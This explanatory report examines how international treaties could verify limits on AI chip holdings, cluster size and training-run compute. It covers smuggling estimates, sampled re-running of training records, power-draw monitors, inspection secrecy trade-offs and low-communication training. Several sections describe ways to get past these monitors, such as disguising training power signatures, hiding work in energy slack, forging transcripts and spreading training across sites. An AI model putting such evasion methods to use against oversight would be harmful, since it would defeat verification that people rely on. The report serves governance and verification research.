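Two cases account for most of the alleged diversion. In one, US prosecutors accused employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent servers on to China. In the other, according to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia found the equivalent of only about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. Treaty inspectors would carry out the same kind of physical count, which in this case showed that some 50,000 chips were missing but not where they were. Epoch AI's estimate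 allows for the possibility that none went to China.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled. He had not acknowledged smuggling to China before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Huang said Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026) and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

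Nvidia has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the Justice Department is also investigating, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed blocked some of Nvidia's attempted inspections. A supplier's staff have no legal right to enter a customer's building unless a contract gives them one. Treaty inspectors would need that right from the start.

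Customs records provide separate evidence. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the price per unit of computing power in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade records can disagree for innocent reasons, so inspectors could treat the gap as a lead but not as a count of smuggled chips.

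*No Red Flags*, by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) of the research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. If that figure refers to server power, it corresponds to about a million H100s, or more H100-equivalents if many of the chips are newer.

A treaty would change the incentives behind this trade. According to Epoch AI, selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so their owners may have little to fear from the Chinese authorities. If China joined a holdings cap, it could require owners to register their chips and offer an amnesty for chips already smuggled in. But China might not report them all, since each declared chip would count against its allowance.

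Some of the computing power that worries American officials would be counted in a different country from the developers using it. Senator Tim Scott said at a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Chinese developers were reported to be remotely using advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

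Foreign suppliers can't report on chips made entirely inside China, but for now the amounts are small. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Multiplying the two puts Huawei's output at about half a percent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei's output would be less than half of Nvidia's even if it grew a hundredfold by 2027.

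But Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 as Chinese production grows. Inspectors would then depend more on visits to Chinese factories. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that plants able to make leading AI chips are too large and complex to build in secret today, so a secret factory is unlikely to fill the gap soon.

### Is a cluster cap easier to check?

Inspectors could enforce a cluster cap without an accurate national total of chips. A hundred undeclared sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents each would use up a fifth of a 500,000 holdings cap, but none would break a cluster cap of 10,000 unless they worked together. Inspectors could concentrate on large sites, which are the easiest to find. Epoch AI, for example, has estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

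Public records of clusters are much less complete than records of chip ownership. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) includes more than 500 systems but only 10–20% of the estimated total, while Epoch AI can trace 78% of chips to an owner. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat their figures for Chinese clusters as lower bounds because much of China's infrastructure is undisclosed.

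Inspectors would also have to check how the chips are connected. A satellite image of two neighbouring buildings doesn't show whether they hold one cluster or two, and a single building can contain several separate clusters. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required cloud providers to report clusters that exceeded both 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic) and 100 gigabits per second of networking. Ansari points out that nobody tested whether such reports would be accurate if a provider tried to evade the rule.

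The most practical check would combine a visit with physical limits on the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart suggest allowing, for example, 128 chips to communicate quickly with one another while restricting their connection to the outside. That connection could carry a model's answers to users but not the much larger amounts of data needed to train across groups. They think engineers could do this with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not need to see any code. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a related tamper-detecting monitor that reports how much data passes between chips.

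Inspectors need to watch the network connections between chips more closely than the chips themselves. Moving 50,000 chips takes trucks and leaves empty racks, whereas technicians can change the connections without moving any chips. An annual inventory might be enough to confirm a state's total number of chips, but checking a cap on cluster size would require permanent monitors or frequent visits.

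A cluster cap of around 100,000 H100-equivalents would therefore be easier to check than a cap on a country's total chips, because a site over the cap would draw about 100 megawatts and inspectors would have few places to visit. A cluster cap of 1,000 H100-equivalents would lose this advantage, because satellites could not reliably find sites that small. Inspectors would have to locate almost every chip in the country, as they would for a cap on total chips, and also check how the chips were connected.

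## How could inspectors check the size of a training run?

Inspectors can count a chip at any time, even when it is switched off. A training run leaves behind only a file of weights and the developer's records. If the records are honest, the size is easy to work out. For each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, a typical language model performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and about four more to work out how the weights should change:

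> training computation ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of tokens

A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

However, the records may be false or incomplete. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectors' work into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared work took place as described, that it complied with the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that no data centres are hidden. A state that wanted to cheat would try to evade the weakest of these checks, so the chance of catching it depends mostly on that check.

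### What counts as one run?

Suppose a treaty capped runs at 10^25 FLOP, and a developer continued to work on the model above. It used 3 × 10^24 FLOP for reinforcement learning. It also had a larger model write training examples, which took 2 × 10^24 FLOP. It then merged its model with another by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. The other model had taken 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the larger model had taken 3 × 10^25 FLOP. In the table, each row adds one item to the row above.

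| What the rule counts | Total FLOP | Within the cap? |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Also reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Also writing the examples | 1.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Also training the model it was merged with | 1.7 × 10^25 | No |
| Also training the larger model | 4.7 × 10^25 | No |

The same model could have an official size of 6 × 10^24 FLOP or nearly eight times that, depending on the counting rule. The last row uses the most inclusive rule, the "compute causal graph" that Aguirre defines in Keep the Future Human's *Compute accounting technical details*. The graph includes every computation that could have changed the model's output by giving a different result. It therefore includes the training of any model that supplied data, and goes back until it reaches material that a human significantly changed. Aguirre's examples don't mention merged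 models, but the definition covers them. If both merged models had started from the same base model, the base model's training would presumably count once.

This rule closes the most loopholes but is the hardest to check. Inspectors would have to trace the history of every model that wrote part of the training data, including models that other companies trained years earlier. With a low cap, the rule would also ban some very small training runs. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B is already over MIRI's limit, so nobody could legally train even a tiny model on its answers. Further training of gpt-oss-120B itself would also be illegal, whereas MIRI's draft allows some.

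Reinforcement learning also needs a clear rule. Before each weight update, the model makes many attempts at a task, and these attempts are a form of inference. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes a developer that uses 95% of its computing for these attempts. A rule that counted only the weight updates would miss nearly all of the developer's computing.

### Training records and sampled re-running

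Much of the later work on checking training runs builds on a design that Shavit (2023) set out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* It has five steps:

1. At random moments, about once every ten days, built-in software pauses each chip and copies the part of the model's weights held in its memory. It then stores a hash of the copy, a short code that practically no other data would produce.
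2. The developer keeps a transcript of every run, which contains the training data in order, the settings and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random from a register, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and collect the hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer hands over the transcript of the run that produced it.
5. On hardware that both sides trust, inspectors repeat a few segments of the run, from one saved copy of the weights to the next, and compare the results. They allow for small differences, because the same calculation can come out slightly differently each time.

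If the training transcript is genuine, inspectors can calculate the size of the run from it. They check the transcript by repeating only small parts of the training, which takes far less computing power than the full run did.

A developer could also report one long run as several short ones, each starting where the last ended. To detect this, Shavit proposes that every declared run start from random weights that a known formula generates from a short number. Inspectors could then regenerate those weights and check whether the run started from them.

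Random sampling works because a large run leaves evidence on many chips. Shavit calculates that inspectors who examined 771 chips a year, out of 100,000 H100s, would have a 90% chance of catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP within 30 days of its end. To have the same chance of catching a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020 (3 × 10^23 FLOP), they would need to examine about 24,300 a year. These odds apply only to runs of at least twice the legal limit, because weights saved during the first half of such a run can show a model that was still within the limit.

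The main weakness is forgery. Researchers first proposed this re-running to let developers prove that they had trained a model, and others soon found ways to fool it. A government could be harder to catch than a thief claiming someone else's model, because it knows the true history of the run and might use more computation on the forgery than on the training. Shavit suggests that developers register their data and settings before they start training, but in reinforcement learning much of the data doesn't exist at that point. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed detecting specially designed data and code as an open problem.

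Re-running also needs hardware that both sides trust. Under Baker and colleagues' plan, the inspectors would supply and guard the chips, while the developer's side would control what information left the building. If inspectors feared hidden flaws in the developer's make of chip, the developer could convert its code to run on the inspectors' chips. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order".

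Working software exists for parts of the method. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a proof of concept that signs and hashes training records so that a checker can detect later changes. It handles small jobs, such as sorting images. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that records a company's fine-tuning and inference and lets customers recompute selected blocks in a protected area of a processor. Both systems check only declared work and do not search for omissions.

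### Is there computing time left over?

Inspectors can look for undeclared work by comparing the declared work with what the chips could have done. The developer passes if the chip time left unaccounted for is too little for a forbidden run. For example, 10,000 H100s running at 40% of peak perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month. If verified records account for 90% of that, the remaining 10% is enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP.

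Chips are idle some of the time, so inspectors need independent evidence of how much computation they did. A power meter outside the operator's control could provide this evidence, because every operation uses energy. But the energy per operation varies with the number format, the data and the voltage, all of which the operator chooses. An operator could run the declared work unusually efficiently and use the saved energy for undeclared work.

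*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much work could be hidden in this way on Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor. In the worst case, metering power could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because capacity is calculated for the declared number format, and hidden work could use a faster one. This worst case assumes that every uncertainty favours the operator, which may be impossible in practice. However, a schedule designed to match the expected energy use still hid work equal to at least 41% of capacity. If inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions and impose further restrictions, the worst case would fall to 5.9%.

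If the same percentages held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the hidden share could complete these runs:

| Size of hidden run | Time with 41% of capacity hidden | Time with 5.9% hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 7 hours | 2 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3 days | 20 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 4 weeks | 6.5 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 9 months | 5.4 years |

Energy accounting is therefore useless for enforcing MIRI's cap at a site this large, even with the extra restrictions. It would be much more useful for a cap of 10^27 FLOP, provided that inspectors could also re-run the declared work.

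### Recognising training from outside

Inspectors could look for signs of training in a chip's power use. Large-scale training alternates between calculating and exchanging updates, often about once a second, while inference has no such rhythm. In April 2026 Ansari noted that nobody had systematically tested classifiers that detect this pattern against operators who disguised their work, but several tests have appeared since.

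Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine types of chip. They then tried 20 families of methods for disguising training. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% against the hardest ones, which were new to the software. An operator could also falsify the readings, so the method needs chips that prevent this.

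Inspectors could avoid that problem by using their own sensor. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, and their software identified training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The most successful disguise mixed small weight updates with large amounts of inference. The software detected 48–88% of these cases, depending on the model, and at least 98% after the researchers added a rule that looked for the brief dip in power during an update.

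Both studies trained their software on examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded only permitted work and flagged anything that looked different, so inspectors would not have to anticipate every disguise. In a test on one H200 chip, this method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would have to focus on alarms that occurred on many chips at once, which a large run should cause.

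The method also depends on a clean recording of permitted work, which inspectors make on the operator's own chips. When Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign that anything was wrong.

A power meter for a whole data centre would be easier to install than one for every chip. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated this kind of metering in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The most effective disguise, which greatly varied the amount of work in each training step, escaped detection in up to 73% of five-minute periods but in at most 13% of runs monitored for a full day. In small training experiments, this disguise required 93–267% more computation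 to reach the same result. The results are encouraging, but nobody has yet tested the method on measurements from a real data centre.

Even a perfect classifier would reveal only that training was happening, not how large the run was. That would be enough to catch a violation at a site that had promised to do only inference. At a site with permission to train, ten legal runs in a row could look the same as one illegal run ten times as long, and inspectors would need the training records to tell them apart. A treaty could reduce this problem by confining all training to a few declared sites.

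Reinforcement learning weakens the check at inference sites too. A developer could generate the attempts there, where they would look like ordinary use, and adjust the weights on a much smaller group of chips elsewhere. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* points out that this split requires little communication, so limits on network traffic between servers might not slow the training much.

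### Recording network traffic

Inspectors could also record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device on every connection to the outside world. The device would hash the traffic for the inspectors, while the operator stored the traffic itself. Inspectors could later request randomly chosen items, check them against the hashes and re-run the work that supposedly produced them. If 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 such requests would have a 96% chance of exposing at least one.

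An operator might try to hide a message in the timing of the traffic or in unused parts of its addressing information, so the device would rewrite both. The device is meant to stop the operator from secretly sending out the results of a training run, including the finished model, but it would not prevent a secret run inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues have specified the device but not built it, and they expect a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

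Inspectors would learn more about the training itself by recording traffic between chips inside the data centre. But Baker and colleagues warn that to capture all of this traffic, manufacturers would have to redesign advanced networking hardware, some of which comes in the same package as the chips.

### Meters on the chip

The most direct solution would be a meter in each chip that counted its operations. The H100 already has counters, but they are debugging tools, and an operator can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari judges that a meter suitable for governance still needs research and development, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to be in enough chips.

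A simple meter would show how many operations a chip had performed but not which model they were used for. A more ambitious design, called FlexHEG, would place a secure processor beside the chip to monitor its instructions and data. The processor could save parts of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

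Governments would have to trust this hardware to withstand each other's best hackers. Baker and colleagues report that 55 vulnerabilities in Intel and AMD security features came to light in 2024 alone. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after making the chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

### Checks that could start now

Human inspectors would not need any of this technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access and could read internal messages, work logs, code and data on chip use. They would have several ways to notice a large run missing from the official records, but the companies would have to show a rival country almost everything.

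Baker and colleagues expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be available sooner than most technical checks. A large run involves many people who might talk. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. But a government could limit a secret run to a small, carefully vetted group, and that group could shrink as AI systems take over more of the work.

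These checks would be the basis of any run cap that took effect in the next year or so. They suit companies with many employees and known offices, but are weaker against a secret government project, where inspectors would not know whom to interview.

### How good must the chip count be?

Every method that relies on records, meters or sensors works only on chips that inspectors know about, so Shavit's design includes a directory of chip owners. Enforcing a cap on training runs therefore requires much of the same chip declaration, supply-chain tracking and searching as enforcing a cap on chip holdings.

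Supporters of a run cap can argue that only large runs matter, so a rougher count would be enough. The table contains two tests of this argument. The middle column applies Shavit's formula to a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% chance of detection. It assumes, unrealistically, that every chip already keeps the necessary records. The last column shows how many hidden H100s could complete a run of that size in a year at 40% of peak speed.

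| Size of run | Known chips to inspect each year | Hidden H100s needed for the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 million | 80 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 150,000 | 800 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 15,000 | 8,000 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 1,500 | 80,000 |

A small team of inspectors could check registered chips for very large training runs. Shavit assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. At that rate, 15 inspectors could look for runs of 10^26 FLOP, but looking for runs of 10^24 FLOP would take about 1,500. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

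The case for relying on a rough count is much weaker for unregistered chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million H100-equivalents to stay untraced. That is more than ten times the number needed for a run of 10^27 FLOP and over a hundred times the number needed for 10^26. A rough count would be safe only if those chips were scattered among owners who could not or would not use them together.

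A state could also combine two small violations, doing half of a forbidden run on hidden chips and half in unexplained time at a declared data centre. Baker and colleagues suggest halving the threshold for each check to allow for this. Under a cap of 10^26 FLOP per run, inspectors could then tolerate only about 4,000 hidden H100s per state. Under a cap on holdings of 10 million chips, hiding that many would put a state over its limit by at most 0.04%, so enforcing the run cap would require a more accurate chip count.

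## What secrets would each kind of inspection expose?

To count chips accurately or check what they computed, inspectors have to see things that a spy would also like to see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to limiting weapons. Their transparency requirement is that the monitoring state must be likely enough to catch a violation that a state would not gain by cheating. Their security requirement is that the monitoring state must not learn so much that it would rather break the agreement and exploit what it knows. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, the states will not reach an agreement, even though both would be better off with one.

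### How the trade-off works

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm secretly and the other tries to detect it. If satellites and spies detect cheating reliably enough, the two can agree without inspections. Otherwise, an agreement requires the first state to let inspectors in. If openness did not weaken that state militarily, the two could always reach an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat, because the first state could allow more inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

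A simplified case with invented numbers shows how the two requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 60 units by secretly breaking a strict cap and lose 20 if its rival caught it. Cheating stops paying when the chance of detection, p, is high enough:

> 20 × p ≥ 60 × (1 − p), so p ≥ 75%

Satellites already give the rival a 40% chance of detecting a violation, and inspections must add 35 percentage points. The rival gains 30 units from keeping the agreement. If each added point also gives it military information worth half a unit, the total is 17.5 units and the rival has no reason to break the agreement. If the sites hold military secrets and each point is worth a full unit, the total is 35 units and the rival would do better to break it. The inspected state could then safely let inspections add only 30 points, five fewer than needed.

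| Case | Detection needed | Most detection the state can safely allow | Agreement possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict cap, civilian sites | 75% | 100% | Yes |
| Strict cap, sites with military secrets | 75% | 70% | No |
| Generous cap, sites with military secrets | 50% | 70% | Yes |

In the last row, the cheater gains only 20 units from a violation, because a few extra chips matter less under a high cap. Coe and Vaynman likewise argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero.

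They expect the trade-off to be worst when the restricted item resembles permitted ones and when inspectors must enter military sites or a generally secretive country. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds that disclosure does more harm when a technology is deeply integrated into military and civilian life. AI computing has most of these features. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that Anthropic has warned that training runs are "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and use general-purpose inputs.

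Coe and Vaynman's evidence includes Iraq, which obstructed inspections in the 1990s after largely giving up its banned weapons. They argue that it feared the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. A state that turns inspectors away from a data centre might likewise be complying with the cap. But Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that both sides must first be willing to make a deal, so secrecy is not always the main obstacle.

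### What a chip count reveals

A full count would give a rival several kinds of useful information:

| What inspectors learn | How a rival could use it |
|---|---|
| Location of each site | To choose targets for attack or espionage |
| Capacity of each site | To estimate what the state can train or run there |
| Growth between counts | To judge how quickly the state can expand |
| Chip models and suppliers | To see which export ban would hurt most |
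| Share of national capacity at each site | To estimate the damage from a single strike |
| Chips assigned to the armed forces | To gauge the size of military AI programmes |

States have already attacked data centres in war. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). Iranian state media said the Bahrain site was a target because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran later declared 18 technology companies legitimate military targets, as the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare* reports. These sites also become more valuable targets as government agencies rely more on AI, a trend that the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes.

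Iran found large AI data centres without a treaty inspection. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* notes that these sites have known addresses and draw hundreds of megawatts, so a rival would learn little more about their location from a chip count. A count would reveal much more about small sites, because satellites cannot reliably find a cluster of 1,000 H100s in an ordinary building, but a registry entry would give its address. A low cap on chip holdings would expose more than a high one, because inspectors would have to count the chips at these small sites.

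An inspector who visits a data centre to count chips could also see where its cooling, transformers and generators are, and whether there are spares. Brookings notes that an attacker can take a large cluster offline by disabling any of these. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* reports that the consultancy Gladstone AI heard of an attack on a single component that could have shut an American AI data centre for months. Remote location checks avoid this exposure, but they can't confirm that nobody has tampered with a chip.

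### What workload inspection reveals

Baker and colleagues point out that checking what the chips are computing could expose secrets such as model weights, algorithms, training data and users' data. On government systems, it could also expose classified tasks. For example, an intelligence agency's questions to a model could show which people or places the agency is watching.

Leaked model weights or algorithms can do more damage than a leaked chip count. A rival that copies the weights has the finished model, while one that learns where a million chips are still has to build or buy its own. Even a trillion-weight model fits on a portable drive. Algorithms are easier to take than weights, because an inspector might remember the main idea.

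Power meters and summary reports expose less, but a rival can combine them with other information. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a treaty under which the United States and China must declare large training runs. Regular reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of outages could show how reliable a country's computing is. A rival that combined these with satellite images, hiring and publications might learn when the next model is due. It could also store the data and analyse it later with better AI.

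Daley therefore expects that better monitoring tools could make agreement harder. If inspectors can infer more from each record, the inspected state will release fewer records. The other side will then be less certain about compliance and ask for more access.

Run caps expose both sets of secrets, because inspectors need an accurate chip count and evidence of what the chips did. A holdings cap exposes only what a chip count reveals. A cluster cap of around 100,000 H100s would expose the least, because inspectors would mostly visit sites that satellites can already see. They would, however, also learn how the chips there are connected.

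### Companies and defence ministries have different fears

*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) says that companies fear competitors will learn the ideas behind their products, while states fear rivals will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems. A commercial laboratory with a well-known data centre would therefore lose little from a chip count. Workload inspection would be a greater threat, because a competitor that obtained the laboratory's model weights could sell the same service.

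A defence ministry with a small, secret cluster might rank the two inspections the other way round. If a registry recorded the cluster's location, an enemy could destroy it in the first hours of a war. The ministry might more readily accept a check that reported only whether the cluster's computing was legal. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests research on monitored data centres in containers, which armed forces could move to undisclosed locations. These would allow workload inspection while keeping secret the location that a chip registry normally records.

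A ministry that ran classified work in a commercial data centre with a known address would not have this preference, because it would have more to fear from workload inspection. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* warns that foreign spies may want to steal AI technology as well as sabotage it, so a government would also want to protect its companies' model weights.

### Can inspectors learn less?

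Daley argues that inspections should be "filterable", meaning that the inspected side should be able to confirm what inspectors collected, kept and passed on, instead of relying on the inspectors' promise to ignore everything else. He says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state.

Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard. The inspected state would first hand over hashes of its records, which reveal nothing about the contents but make any later changes detectable. It would then send the records themselves to the neutral centre, where software that both sides had examined would check them and release only a yes-or-no answer.

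A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit of information. A thousand checks a day for a year would reveal at most 365,000 bits, or about 46 kilobytes, which is far too little to contain a model's weights. The pattern of answers might still show when a laboratory was training.

OpenMined, a non-profit, has demonstrated a similar exchange with the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They showed how organisations could inspect a program together and then run it on each other's private data. The demonstration relied on technology like confidential computing, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips that protects data during processing. Harack thinks this is good enough for commercial models but would not rely on it to protect state secrets from the United States or China.

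Inspectors would get little explanation for the answer they received. If it were "no", they could not tell a violation from a software fault without looking further, which the inspected state might refuse to allow. The neutral centre would also hold both sides' secrets in one building, so a single breach could expose them all.

**Jointly trusted hardware.** Both sides must also believe that the checking equipment does nothing but check. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey that concluded no single technique can give enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. A saboteur could alter a chip's design or its transistors, or swap part of the package. According to Harack and colleagues, fully checking a finished advanced chip would probably destroy it. They prefer simpler devices outside the AI chip, which the two sides could produce together on older manufacturing lines, perhaps after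 several months of focused work.

Cankaya and colleagues' traffic recorder does not need a processor that both sides trust. An optical splitter, which has no processor, would give the operator a copy of every signal sent to the inspectors, so the operator could confirm that only hashes left the building. But the recorder would not monitor work inside the data centre, and the operator would have to keep records that thieves would want.

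**Sampling** a few thousand random records exposes only a tiny fraction of customers' data. It protects model weights much less, because inspectors need a saved copy of the model to repeat even a short piece of training. A single sample can therefore contain the most valuable secret in the building. Inspectors can also easily miss small violations. If 0.001% of records were false, a sample of 3,200 would have about a 3% chance of including one.

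A state could hand over hashes of its records now and the records themselves months later, when they would be less useful to a rival. But inspectors would lose early warning. With a six-month delay, they would discover a month-long run well after the developer had finished it and perhaps copied the model. Delay does less harm to a cap on chip holdings, because a state can still remove excess chips when inspectors find them, though the state could have trained a model on them in the meantime.

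Harack and colleagues advise states not to put AI facilities next to sensitive equipment such as advanced weapons. Inspectors could then enter civilian data centres without seeing military secrets. States would lose some of the convenience of shared buildings and commercial cloud services, and they would still have to decide how to treat the military sites.

### Would a military exemption make the caps meaningless?

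An unlimited exemption for military sites would undermine any cap, since a government could call its largest data centre military. If the exemption covered military tasks instead, inspectors would have to look at the work to confirm that it qualified, which the exemption was meant to avoid.

A fixed allowance is more promising. The table compares different allowances with holdings caps of 10 million and 500,000 H100-equivalents. The last column gives the largest run that the exempt chips could complete in a year at 40% of peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic.

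| Exempt H100s | Share of a 10 million cap | Share of a 500,000 cap | Largest run in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 2% | 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP |
| 100,000 | 1% | 20% | 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP |

If a holdings cap is meant to preserve a balance between states, a cap of 10 million chips could tolerate any of these allowances, but a run cap could not. With 100,000 exempt chips, a state could break every run cap proposed so far, and even 1,000 could exceed Scher and colleagues' limit twelve times over. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information but consider the danger of superintelligence worse.

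If a cap on chip holdings allowed a country a set number of chips for military use, inspectors could enforce that allowance without learning where the military chips were. Factories would report how many chips they had delivered to the country, and inspectors would count the chips at civilian sites. The number delivered, minus those scrapped and those at civilian sites, could not exceed the allowance. This would work only for chips made after tracing began, because the country could leave older ones out of its opening declaration.

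Under a run cap, the exempt chips would need physical limits on what they could train. The two sides could jointly seal small groups of chips in containers, each with an outside connection fast enough for inference but too slow for ordinary training. The ministry could then move the containers wherever it liked, and inspectors could check the seals when the containers came back for maintenance. But the limit would fail if the ministry could train one model across many containers over slow connections.

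## Can training spread across many sites defeat a limit on cluster size?

A limit on cluster size depends on chips needing to share a building, or very fast links, to train one model. In ordinary training they do, because they must combine their updates to the weights after every step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, chips exchange these updates several times a second, so one slow link delays all of them.

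The updates are also large. For a model with 5 billion weights, which is small by current standards, one update is 80 gigabits at 16 bits per weight. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that ordinary training of DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, would take about 5,000 years over a typical home connection with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second.

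### Training in separate groups

Low-communication training avoids most of this traffic. The best-known method is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every group of chips starts with the same weights.
2. Each group trains alone on its own data for H steps.
3. Each group works out how far its weights have moved since the start of the round and sends only this net change.
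4. An outer step averages the changes, updates the shared weights and returns them to every group.

In its simplest form, the update is:

> Δₘ = θ_old − θₘ
>
> Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M
>
> θ_new = θ_old − α × Δ

Here θ_old stands for the shared weights at the start of the round, θₘ for the weights group m reaches after H steps on its own, M for the number of groups, and α for the size of the outer step. Suppose one weight starts at 0.50, and two groups move it to 0.40 and 0.46. These are reductions of 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07, so with α = 1 the new shared weight is 0.43, the average of the two results. DiLoCo's developers got better models by adding momentum, which carries part of the previous rounds' direction into the new update.

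If the groups exchange data once every 100 steps instead of after every step, total traffic falls a hundredfold. Epoch AI reports that the original DiLoCo experiments went up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. But each exchange still sends all the data at once, so the links need high peak bandwidth. Streaming DiLoCo, a 2025 version of the method, lowers this peak by dividing the model into fragments and sending them at different times, while the groups keep training.

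Even then, every group has to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Google DeepMind that removed this requirement in April 2026. Each group sends its fragments to a central synchroniser, which can update the shared model after receiving fragments from just one group. The synchroniser waits a little longer for others if there is time, and gives more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that breaks down can rejoin later.

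Google developed Decoupled DiLoCo mainly to make training more reliable. If each chip failed once a year on average, a cluster of 1.2 million would have a failure about every 26 seconds. In a simulation of that case, ordinary training spent 58% of its time on useful work, even when it could continue with fewer chips after a failure. Decoupled DiLoCo with eight groups spent 88%. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to improve these methods, whether or not a treaty limits their clusters.

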